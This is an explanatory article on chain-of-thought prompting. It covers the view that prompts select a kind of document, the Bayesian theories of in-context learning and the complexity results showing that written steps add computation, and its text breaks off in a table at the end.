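# Chain-of-thought prompting as document framing in pretrained language models

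## Base models, worked solutions and the first step-by-step prompts

Chain-of-thought prompting means writing a language model's input so that the model produces intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before its answer. An answer without these steps is called a direct answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that it raised the accuracy of very large models on arithmetic word problems.

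Researchers still disagree about why chain-of-thought prompting works. One proposal is that the prompt looks like the opening of a document in which working comes before the result, such as a textbook solution, and the model, which was pretrained to continue text, carries on in the same way. Document framing is the general practice of writing a prompt so that the wanted output is the likely continuation of a recognisable kind of text.

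### How a base model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000. Multiplying the probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

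Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this product is high for existing text, mostly web pages, books and code. A base model has had this training and no later training to follow instructions.

To generate text, a program feeds the prompt to the model, picks one token from the resulting distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a prompt yields one fixed continuation, though not necessarily the most probable one overall. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution, so the same prompt can give a different text each time.

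A base model continues a question with text that is likely to follow it, which may not be an answer. A word problem about apples might come from a worksheet, where the next line is another problem. It might also come from an answer key, where a bare number follows, or from a forum post that goes on to complain about the homework. A full solution is only one of several reasonable continuations.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran into this effect in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They had to stop generation at the string "Q:" for every model family they tested except the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, because the other models went on to write their own questions and answers. An early LessWrong post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, gives a clearer example. Its writer had been giving GPT-3 sums in a fixed wording. When it came to 455 plus 38, GPT-3 wrote another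 question in the same wording, about 0 and 9, instead of an answer.

Even when a base model answers a question, it tends to answer at once. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *NN Inner Monologue*, suggests that writing which shows its working is rare in the text that models learn from, so a model produces it only if a prompt steers it there. Branwen offers this as speculation. Worked solutions are fairly common in textbooks and on tutoring sites, so the claim has to be that they are uncommon relative to questions followed by only a short answer.

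### Instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

Few people now use a base model directly. Developers usually train it further, on requests paired with good replies or on human judgements of its replies, to produce an instruction-tuned model, which treats a question as a request. A reasoning model gets further training, usually reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers and leads it to write long stretches of reasoning first. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning models as specially trained cousins of ordinary language models, and as still new in 2024.

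If a base model writes out steps after a certain phrase, the habit must come from its training text together with the prompt. An instruction-tuned model that does the same may have learned the habit from the replies its developers rewarded, so the experiment is much weaker evidence that training documents explain chain-of-thought prompting.

Much of the best-known evidence is limited as evidence about base models because it comes partly from instruction-tuned ones. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their experiments on text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and also tested the original GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Wei and colleagues used PaLM, a base model, and versions of GPT-3 that they believed were instruction-tuned.

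### One problem, three prompts

Wei and colleagues introduce their method with two problems. The first, about tennis balls, is a worked example, meaning a question with its written solution and answer. The second, about apples, is the question the model has to solve. A few-shot prompt places several worked examples before the real question, but the illustration shows only one for brevity.

The alternative, which Kojima and colleagues proposed four months later, drops the examples and puts a phrase at the start of the reply. This phrase is the zero-shot cue. In slightly shortened wording, the three layouts look like this for the apples problem:

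| Part of the text | Few-shot prompt, direct answer | Few-shot prompt, chain of thought | Zero-shot cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same | None |
| Example answer | The answer is 11. | Roger started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | None |
| Real question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. How many are there? | The same | The same |
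| Opening of the reply | "A:" | "A:" | "A: Let's think step by step." |
| What the model adds | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. | Reasoning, from which a second prompt extracts the answer |

In their experiments, Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for every free-response arithmetic benchmark. They did not change the model. The baseline used the same kind of prompt without the reasoning in each example.

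That baseline is also a framed document. An example whose answer reads "The answer is 11" puts the result immediately after the question, so a model that continues the pattern answers without writing out any working. The comparison is therefore between documents with working and documents without it, rather than between a framed prompt and a neutral one. It would be hard to say what a neutral prompt for a base model is.

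Wei and colleagues considered calling the written steps a solution but preferred "chain of thought", partly because solutions and explanations in earlier research typically came after the final answer. The model generates text from left to right, so the steps can influence the answer only if they come before it.

The zero-shot cue requires running the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The program then adds the reasoning and an answer phrase to the first prompt and feeds the combined text back to the model. The answer phrase for arithmetic is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions have their own versions. The program takes the first number in the new continuation as the answer, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

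Few-shot prompts do not need the second pass because their examples end in a fixed form that the model copies. A zero-shot prompt has no such pattern, and the reasoning could trail off or reach the length limit, which was 128 tokens for most of the models. The answer phrase makes the model state an answer. It is also a small piece of framing, because "Therefore" presents the number as the result of the text above it.

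The direct-answer baseline in this study also used an answer phrase, "The answer (arabic numerals) is", but placed it straight after the question. As with the few-shot baseline, the wording makes intermediate steps very unlikely. Both teams used greedy decoding in their main experiments.

Studies of chain-of-thought prompting often use two sets of problems, GSM8K and MultiArith. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced GSM8K in 2021. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems that take several steps, and its test set has 1,319 questions averaging 47 words. MultiArith is older and easier, with 600 multi-step arithmetic problems of about 32 words each. Both are useful for testing chain-of-thought prompting because the technique helps little on problems that need only one step.

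### From algebra rationales to chain of thought

Having a model write its working before its answer predates the term "chain-of-thought prompting". In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) wanted to build a system that could solve algebra word problems. Solving one takes a series of arithmetic operations, in effect a small program, which is very hard to infer from a question and its answer alone. They therefore built a dataset of 100,000 questions with answers and rationales, which are short passages of ordinary language and formulas leading to the result, and trained a model to generate the rationale before the answer. They reasoned that the intermediate results indicate the program's structure even though nobody writes the program down. The dataset, now known as AQuA, is a multiple-choice benchmark that both of the 2022 studies used.

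This model had learned from rationales collected for the purpose. Three years later, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model writes the story in response to what the player types, got a similar effect from a prompt. The game's paying users gained access to "Dragon", a model based on GPT-3, in July 2020. According to Branwen, Dragon failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when asked directly, but could often solve the problem if players set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through it one step at a time.

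Alex Reisner retold the story in The Atlantic in April 2026. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of that article, users of the forum 4chan made the discovery. One of them remarked that a system based on human language would naturally have to be talked to like a person before it gave a sensible answer. This is already close to document framing, because the player writes a scene containing someone who can do arithmetic and the model supplies what such a person would say next.

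The episode is weak evidence because players shared the successes that impressed them and kept no count of failures. Dragon was also not quite the raw GPT-3, since the game's developers had trained it further on text adventures. That training was still next-token prediction on existing text, not training to follow instructions, but it would have exposed the model to more dialogue between characters.

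*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* comes from the same months and the same game, and gives much more detail. Lara Translate names its writer as Zach Robertson, later a doctoral student at Stanford. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, Robertson first asked the model how this might be done, then split the job between two separate sessions. One removed the first number from the list, and the other added that number to a running total. Given the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the two sessions reached the correct total of 21 after two retries prompted by unhelpful replies.

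GPT-3 did less well on the larger sums. In one run it gave 455 plus 38 as 483, and Robertson explained that it had not carried the 1. It got the next two sums right (278 plus 56, and 245 plus 76) without writing out any working. For 115 plus 23 it wrote out steps that looked like column addition, including a carried 1, but followed almost none of the method and arrived at 1241.

A commenter on the post worried that people would be most impressed by cases where the human was doing much of the work through the prompt. That concern partly applies here, because Robertson chose how to divide the task and passed the results from one session to the other. In chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, the model writes all the steps in a single text.

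Whether the players "invented" the technique depends on what counts as inventing it. In 2017, Ling and colleagues trained a model to write steps before answers. The players seem to have been the first to find that a general model, with no training on rationales for the task, would do the same if the surrounding text prompted it to. Reynolds and McDonell studied such prompts more deliberately in 2021, including the phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure its effect across benchmarks.

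Meanwhile, other researchers continued with fine-tuning, training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on written solutions to GSM8K problems. The largest version solved 33% of the test questions, and 55% with a verifier, a second model used to score candidate solutions and select the best one. Recchia (2021), in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3, on step-by-step demonstrations of longhand division with remainders. Relatively few demonstrations taught the model a task on which earlier researchers had reported accuracy below 40% after two million ordinary training examples.

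In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave a general reason for writing steps down and ran a controlled comparison. The reason is that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of processing before it produces the next token, however hard the problem is. If it can first write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", it can spend more processing on harder problems and look back at earlier results. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model first records that 9 plus 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 makes 8, and then gives the answer, 86.

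"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) fine-tuned models to add numbers of up to eight digits and also tested them on nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one improved steadily as model size increased.

Their few-shot tests are more informative about base models, because they used a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters that saw only a handful of solved examples and had no fine-tuning. Its accuracy at evaluating polynomials was 8.8% when given four examples with direct answers and 20.1% when given four with scratchpads. Its accuracy at predicting the output of short artificial Python programs was 11% with direct answers and 26.5% with scratchpads.

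The Python result depends on a change to the scoring rule. The model kept using the variable name from inside the function, `v0`, where the format required `output`, and under the original rule its accuracy with the scratchpad was roughly zero. Nye and colleagues changed the rule to accept `v0`. The change is fair if the aim is to measure computation, but the error shows how loosely a base model can follow a format from three examples. Scratchpads also didn't always help. When the team fine-tuned on only 374 programming problems written by people, direct prediction reached 10% and the scratchpad 5%.

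Later writers sometimes separate scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, whereas a chain of thought lists intermediate values without managing them. The distinction helps describe how orderly the text is, but the mechanism is the same, since the model conditions on tokens it has already generated in both cases.

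Branwen also argues that if a problem takes *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is *pⁿ*. Five steps at 90% give about 59%, and five steps at 99% give about 95%. Breaking a problem into easier steps could therefore greatly improve accuracy if it makes each step more reliable. The formula also suggests that small models gain little because their error rate per step stays too high. However, real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the formula doesn't explain why writing a step down should make it more reliable.

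The ingredients were all available by the end of 2021, and Wei and colleagues combined them in January 2022. They argued that good rationales are expensive to collect in the quantities that fine-tuning needs, and that ordinary few-shot prompts do poorly on problems that require reasoning. A few worked examples in plain language avoid both difficulties, and one model can then handle many tasks without retraining.

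There are three competing explanations for the improvement. The first is that the prompt selects a kind of document in which careful working leads to a correct answer, and so draws out an ability the model already has. The second is that the written steps do part of the computation, because each new token gives the model another round of processing and a stored result to build on. The third is that the model copies the form of reasoning it has seen, which makes it more accurate only when that form happens to fit the problem.

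## The view that the prompt selects a kind of document

The phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic. If a model solves more word problems after reading it, the model must already have learned how to solve them, and the phrase only affects whether it uses what it learned. The same is largely true of a few-shot prompt, since eight worked problems are far too few to teach multiplication from scratch. This is the basic argument that a prompt locates an ability the model already has.

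### Locating a task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, made this argument about GPT-3 a year before chain-of-thought prompting had a name. They argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from the examples in its prompt, which mainly indicate which of its many already learned tasks to perform. They called this task location, and were responding to OpenAI's presentation of GPT-3 as a model that learns tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

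They tested this on translation. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach French vocabulary, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known French already. If the pairs only identify the task, a prompt that identifies it equally clearly without them should work as well. They tried several prompt layouts on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

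| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's layout, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's layout, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The same labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the plain labels without examples beat ten examples in OpenAI's layout, and adding ten examples to the labels gained only 0.1 points. On Babbage, however, the labels alone scored slightly lower than OpenAI's layout with ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples for a model that was probably Curie, higher than any score in the table. Examples may therefore do more than locate the task when there are many of them, but Reynolds and McDonell could not run a prompt that long.

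When OpenAI's layout was used without examples, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. These are good continuations of a French text or a worksheet. Adding a single example could lower scores because GPT-3 sometimes treated it as the start of a story and continued it. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that excluding the cases where GPT-3 never attempted the task would close most of the gap between its scores with no examples and with 64, but they did not check.

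They concluded from this that a good prompt for a base model must be inconsistent with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one, because a prompt yields a distribution over the ways that *any* writer might continue it.

### Prompts that delay the verdict

For problems that need reasoning, the unwanted continuation is an immediate answer. Reynolds and McDonell gave two reasons to avoid it. First, a model that answers in its first token has only a single pass of computation to find the answer. This reason belongs to the rival view that the steps do the computing. Second, once the answer is in the text, the model tends to rationalise it in the reasoning that follows, which cannot improve the answer.

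They therefore proposed openings that lead into reasoning before an answer, such as "For a problem like this," or "Let's consider each of these answer choices". To detect when the reasoning had finished, their program computed, after every generated token, the probability that the next words would be "Thus, the correct answer is", and it inserted those words when the probability peaked. In effect, they used the model's own predictions about where a conclusion belongs in a document to choose when to prompt for one.

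They scored only translation. For the step-by-step prompts they printed a few examples, which the largest GPT-3 model generated at a temperature of zero, and these are not impressive as problem solving. One asks for f(f(3)) when f(x) = x·x. After "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3·3) = 3·3·3 = 27, but the right answer is 81. Another is a multiple-choice analogy, "braggart is to modesty". The same phrase produced a sensible four-step plan, but the printed text ends before GPT-3 chooses an option.

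The prompts clearly changed the kind of text GPT-3 wrote, but the examples show no sign that its answers improved. The selection view has to explain both observations.

### The arithmetic of selection

A formula makes the idea precise. Let *d* stand for a kind of document, such as an answer list or a worked solution. Then

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_d p(d | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, d)

The first factor is the probability that the text is a document of kind *d*, given the prompt. The second is the probability of the answer in a document of that kind. A prompt can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything, by shifting probability towards the kinds of document in which the correct answer is more likely.

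Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a bare word problem could be part of only two kinds of document. Answer lists have a prior probability of 0.95, and the model gets 15% of answers right when it continues one. Worked solutions have a prior of 0.05, and the model gets 60% right. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.1725, or about 17%.

Now add a cue that is 200 times likelier to appear in a worked solution than in an answer list. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by 200. The odds of a worked solution were 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19, and become 200 to 19. That is a share of 200/219, or about 91%. Accuracy becomes

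0.087 × 0.15 + 0.913 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56, or about 56%.

The model has the same two abilities as before and uses the better one far more often.

Worked examples change the odds in the same way. If each example is ten times more likely to appear in a collection of worked solutions than in an answer list, and the examples are independent given the kind of document, then each one multiplies the odds in favor of a collection of worked solutions by ten.

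| Worked examples in the prompt | Odds of a worked solution | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 17% |
| 1 | 10 to 19 | 34% | 31% |
| 2 | 100 to 19 | 84% | 53% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 19 | 98% | 59% |

Accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, because selection alone can't lift it above the 60% that the model achieves in worked solutions. An example with a bare answer lowers accuracy. If it is ten times more likely to appear in an answer list than in a worked solution, the share of worked solutions falls to about 0.5% and accuracy to about 15%. On these numbers, a few-shot baseline with direct answers slightly understates the model's accuracy on the question alone.

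These averages apply when replies are sampled. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so a cue that raises the probability of worked solutions from somewhat below half to somewhat above it can change nearly every reply.

A strength of this account is that one mechanism covers prompts that look very different. The patient character in an AI Dungeon story, the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote, and the five-word cue are all much more common before written-out working than before a bare number. The formula is not evidence for the account, because it is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over texts. The empirical claim is that the model's behaviour follows recognisable kinds of document, and that prompts work mainly through the first factor.

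### Inference from examples

Theorists have used the same idea to prove results about in-context learning, a model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that real documents stay on one subject. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the earlier sentences that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document its latent concept.

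Their prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". A jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is very improbable in ordinary text such as a biography, so they ask whether a model can still infer the concept. In their mathematical model, each document has a randomly drawn concept θ, which fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that generates the words. The prediction for a prompt then has the form of the mixture above, with an integral over concepts instead of a sum over kinds of document.

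The proof compares each wrong concept with the right one, θ*. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to θ* is its prior weight times exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If this average settles at a negative number, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially and the prediction converges on the best one available. Xie and colleagues show that the average settles at a negative number when each example carries more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. They call this condition distinguishability.

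The theorem also assumes that the model has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in pretraining. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not strongly favour one concept over another, and every transition must be possible under the right concept.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text built to this design. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and experiments with altered text showed that the hidden concepts were crucial to this learning. In some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few, which resembles the drop in performance that Reynolds and McDonell saw with one translation example.

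The output in this analysis is a single token, so the theory does not cover chain of thought directly. However, the error falls as the examples get longer, even when the distinguishability condition fails, because every token in an example is evidence about the concept. A worked solution is much longer than a bare answer, so it should identify the task more precisely.

### Steps as evidence about the task

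Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, develop that observation into a theory. In one illustration, the prompt pairs "The US" with 2 and "France" with 66, then asks for the number that goes with "Japan". The rule, which is to double the country's telephone code, is hard to guess from the answers alone but obvious once each example mentions the code. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 for Japan only when the examples mentioned the code.

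In their model, a task θ generates a question, then a series of steps, then an answer, and each part depends on θ and on everything before it. They prove that a perfectly trained model given *n* worked examples forms a probability distribution over tasks and averages its predictions over that distribution. If there are finitely many possible tasks and each differs from the true one by at least a margin λ, their bound on the error from not knowing the task shrinks in proportion to e^(−λn). The bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the task's prior probability in pretraining, so a task that is a hundred times rarer has a bound ten times as large.

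They also proved that, averaged over tasks, worked examples are at least as good as examples with direct answers. This does not hold for every task, and they constructed one to show how it can fail. The task is arithmetic on city names, where each name stands for the city's longitude rounded to a whole number, so Paris plus Beijing is 2 + 116 = 118. They gave GPT-4 ten examples and tested it on 200 questions.

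| What the examples contain before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.5% |
| The full reasoning | 81.5% |
| One city's longitude | 70.5% |
| Population facts about one city | 2.5% |
| The population facts and one longitude | 66% |
| The population facts and both longitudes | 80% |

GPT-4 got 59.5% right when the examples gave only answers, so it could evidently do much of this task without seeing any reasoning. Adding true but irrelevant sentences about the population of London reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The selection view can explain this drop, because the examples now point to a different task, in which demographic facts lead to a number. Examples that gave only one of the two longitudes produced half the gain of full reasoning, and a single longitude looks more like a hint about the rule than a calculation. But a longitude is also an intermediate result, so the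 experiment cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-4 is also instruction-tuned, and a base model might react differently.

The most questionable assumption in Hu and colleagues' theory is that each pretraining document consists of many independent examples of one task, with the steps written out. Some web documents are like that, such as worksheets with solutions, but most web text looks nothing like them.

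Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that this comes close to assuming what the theory should explain. They suppose instead that each pretraining document involves one simple task, such as multiplying or subtracting. A word problem needs several of these tasks in a particular order, which may never have occurred in training. The worked examples show the model which sequence of familiar sub-tasks to follow. They think this is the main role of chain of thought, and that theories about extra computation leave out the model's uncertainty about what to do.

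They measure that uncertainty as ambiguity, which is one minus the probability of the most probable task. "Albert Einstein was" is highly ambiguous because it could lead to "German", "a physicist" or "wise". With *m* direct-answer examples, the error from ambiguity shrinks roughly like aᵐ, where *a* is below 1 if the examples are clear enough. With *m* worked examples, it shrinks roughly like aᵐᴷ, where any two candidate sequences of sub-tasks differ in more than *K* steps. For example, using the invented values *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 3, four direct-answer examples give a factor of about 0.06, and four worked examples give about 0.0002.

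These guarantees depend on strong assumptions and an impractically large model. Jiao and colleagues have to assume that a separator makes the model almost forget the text before it, and that no candidate sequence is vastly more probable than another at the outset. They prove the result for a one-block transformer whose width grows like the vocabulary size raised to the power n + 1, where n is the text length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of ten tokens, that is about 5 × 10⁵¹.

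The bound for worked examples has a more basic problem. It includes a term for the mismatch between the sequences in pretraining and those the prompt might call for, divided by the prompt's probability. By the paper's own definitions, this term is at least 1 if all the candidate sequences are new to the model. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the case it was meant to explain. Worked examples may still reveal an order of familiar steps, but the proof does not establish this.

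### Why working is not the default

The selection view explains why a base model does not write out its working unprompted, even if doing so would improve its answer. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what a text says next, whether or not that helps solve the problem in the text. If a training text gives only "27" after a question, a model that predicted three lines of working would score worse on that text.

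People also do much of their reasoning in their heads or on scratch paper and publish only the result. Reynolds and McDonell list this as one of the main differences between a language model and a human writer, who can think silently between words. Branwen's speculation in *NN Inner Monologue* about the rarity of written working relies on a similar contrast between GPT-3 and PaLM, which have no separate memory that they update from token to token, and the people whose texts they imitate, who had one.

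In the invented example, the prior of 0.05 represented this rarity. Branwen gives no measurement of the real figure, which surely varies by subject. Proofs and physics solutions usually show their steps, while trivia answers almost never do, so the default should vary too.

### Which training documents matter

The theories all assume that the model's reasoning draws on particular kinds of training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for that text directly. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an output would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. Removing the document and retraining the model would measure its influence exactly but take far too much computation.

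They applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The models answered the reasoning questions step by step. These questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points and solving simple linear equations.

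For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the low figures for reasoning were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

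The influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about slopes, documents containing the formula or code that implements it appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation seemed to come from the formatting of the steps, but most came from the procedure.

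This is good evidence that the models don't simply look up memorised answers, at least on easy mathematics. It also fits the view that they draw on documents that demonstrate a method. It fits less well with the simple view that the prompt selects one genre, because the skill seems to come from several genres, even if the reply resembles only one. One of the highly influential documents was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question with a one-line solution. Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance.

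The study also has no condition in which the models answer the reasoning questions directly. In terms of the mixture formula, it helps explain where the 60% accuracy in worked solutions might come from, but not whether a cue moves the model towards worked solutions. The sample was 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so it could have missed rare documents that matter a great deal. The team computed the documents' side of the calculation on base models, but instruction-tuned versions wrote the answers, and the team ignored the effect of instruction tuning.

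### What selection leaves unexplained

The idea that the prompt selects a kind of document explains well why the model writes steps, but not why the answer is better after them. In the invented example, the whole gain came from the assumed difference between 15% and 60%.

Chain-of-thought prompting may help partly because worked solutions come from more careful writers, whose answers are more often correct than those in a forum post full of guesses. This cannot be the main explanation, because the answer list at the back of a textbook is about as accurate as the worked solutions in the middle. A model that predicted answer lists perfectly would give correct answers without any working. Real models fail at this, and their failure has to do with how hard it is to produce the number in one step.

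The Bayesian theories show this gap. In the ideal case that Hu and colleagues analyse, the model has learned the true distribution of answers for every task. Once it has identified the task, writing out the steps does not improve its performance, because sampling the steps and then the answer gives the same distribution of answers as sampling the answer directly. Worked examples therefore help in that setting only by helping the model identify the task. Such help may matter for arithmetic on city names, where the rule is obscure, but that is much less plausible for a problem about apples in a cafeteria, where the question makes the task clear.

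The selection view is therefore at its strongest as part of an explanation. As a complete one, it makes predictions that could turn out to be false:

- A prompt that firmly establishes a careful source, such as a mathematics textbook, but requires the answer at once should bring most of the gain. If the gain disappears along with the steps, then the steps matter in themselves.
- A base model that continues a bare question many times should occasionally write out working unprompted, and those replies should be about as accurate as replies to a chain-of-thought prompt.
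- Cues should work in proportion to how much likelier they are before worked solutions than before other text. Two cues with the same meaning could then differ greatly, which is a matter for tests of cue wording.
- The first few worked examples should bring most of the benefit, and changes to them should matter only if they make the text look like a different kind of document or point to a different task. Tests that alter the examples bear on this.
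- A model whose training text contains more worked solutions should need less prompting to produce them, and the cue should add little for a model that already writes its working by default.

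## The view that the written steps do the computing

A model that answers the cafeteria problem directly has to get from the question to 9 without writing any steps. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", it only has to add 3 and 6. On the view that the written steps do the computing, this is the main reason chain-of-thought prompting works, and the prompt matters only because it makes the model write the steps. Each written token becomes input for later ones, so the text stores the intermediate results of a calculation that the model could not have finished, or would have finished less reliably, without writing them down.

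### How much work goes into one token

Nye and colleagues noted that a model has a fixed number of layers and so does a fixed amount of processing per token. The computing view depends on how much of that processing can happen in sequence. GPT-3, PaLM and nearly all language models since are transformers. A transformer computes a hidden state for each token at each layer, using states from the layer below at the same position and earlier ones. A result from layer 5 is therefore available to layer 6 but not to layer 3. If every operation in a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the whole sequence has to fit into the available layers. A longer prompt adds tokens, which lets the model do more operations in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

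Writing a token gets around this limit. The model writes the top layer's result as a token, which then enters the bottom layer as input and passes through every layer again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. After writing a hundred tokens, the model has made a hundred passes in sequence, and each could build on the tokens from earlier passes.

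Some problems need this more than others. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and rearranges the cups 128 times. An observer can find the ball by following the rearrangements in order, or by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the number of rearrangements, and complexity theorists believe that no method can keep it fixed. By contrast, a circuit with suitable gates can find the majority of any number of votes in a fixed number of rounds.

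### What the theorems prove

The class TC⁰ makes "a fixed number of rounds" precise. It contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows at most polynomially with the input. These circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and majority gates that can take any number of inputs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what more it can solve by writing intermediate tokens first, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

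| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | At least everything that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input one item at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Tracking the order of the five cups, for example, takes 120 states, one for each possible order. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which includes most of what people would call practical computation. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably cost too much in practice.

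Li and colleagues prove a similar result with a construction in which the written steps carry out the computation. For any circuit with T gates, there is a transformer that imitates it in T steps, writing the value of one gate at each step. For example, if a circuit negates its first input and then computes the AND of the result and its second input, the transformer writes the negated value, then attends to that token and the second input and writes the final value. If its arithmetic rounds to a fixed number of bits and it writes no steps, such a transformer cannot determine whether a long string contains an even number of ones.

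Their proof also explains why a few steps add so little computing power. Ten steps with two possible tokens each allow 1,024 different chains, and a circuit can try all of them at once. If the number of steps grows only like log n, the number of possible chains grows polynomially, so a larger circuit of the same fixed depth can do the same computation without the written steps. The gain comes when the number of steps grows faster than log n.

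Some of these separations depend on unproved conjectures. For instance, the claim that a transformer without steps cannot track the cups assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

### Small transformers on serial problems

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five items, which is the cups problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than picking one of five at random. Models that wrote out each partial result did far better, even with very few layers.

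The second group's training data contained all the partial results, so it may have done better because it had more to learn from. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the partial results as it read the input, without ever feeding them back in. This training helped, but on the serial problems it never worked as well as writing the steps. The benefit of writing the steps therefore came partly from having the partial results available as input.

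He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, directly measured how far into an input a model could keep a running product correct without writing anything. The model had to multiply elements of a group of 60 rearrangements, so a guess would be right one time in 60.

| Layers | Elements tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
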